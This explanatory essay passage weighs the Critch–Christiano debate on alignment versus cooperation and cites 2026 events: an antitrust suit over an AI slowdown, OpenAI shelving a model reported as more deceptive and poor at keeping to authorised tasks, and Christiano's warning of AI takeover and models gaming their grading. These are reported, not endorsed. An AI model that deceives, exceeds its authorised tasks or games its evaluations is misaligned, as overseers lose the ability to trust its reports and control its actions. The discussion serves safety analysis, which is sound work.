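Everyone in these exchanges thinks that alignment is useful and that competition can do harm. Critch wants more work on both alignment and cooperation, and Christiano agreed that the world would be safer if people could reach good agreements more often. Much of their quarrel was about whether a new researcher should choose alignment or cooperation, and their disagreements about the world itself are narrower.

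| Question | Aligned AI would probably prevent the catastrophe if | It might not if |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cost to keep people in charge? | The cost is tiny, or people pay it once | Every careful decision loses ground to a faster rival |
| Who controls large organisations? | Their leaders, who can change what the AI is for | Pressures that the leaders also have to obey |
| Does greater intelligence make agreements easier? | AI can check promises and find better deals | AI also invents better threats and tricks |
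| Whom does the AI serve? | People who have the power to act on its advice | Organisations, or people without power |

Researchers could study some of this now by having AI systems of unequal ability bargain with each other and checking whether the weaker system's users lose more as the gap grows. Kulveit's group began such experiments but had to scale them down for lack of money. Researchers could also measure how much human review of its AI's decisions slows a company, and whether the delay shrinks as the AI improves. Neither study would show how governments behave when they believe their survival is at stake.

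### Evidence from 2026

Critch's remark about antitrust law now has a concrete example. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

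The suit is only an allegation, but it shows that competitors who slow down together face a legal risk. Leaders who say they favour a slowdown while their companies keep releasing models also resemble Critch's boards, each wishing the others would stop. But governments can change the law, as Shulman's argument requires. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

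Ten days after the suit, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

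OpenAI held the model back without waiting for its competitors to do the same, which is evidence against the strongest version of Critch's story, in which competition keeps every company from being careful. But the delay was short, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and a single case doesn't show what a company would do if caution meant falling permanently behind. The aligned AI in this dispute is also still partly hypothetical, since a leading company's model failed its alignment tests.

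Christiano has become very worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is consistent with his 2021 warning that commercial pressure might not produce enough alignment, because customers might be satisfied with systems that only appeared to do a good job. His new warning is about misaligned AI, so it does not mean he now accepts Critch's account of how aligned AI could fail.
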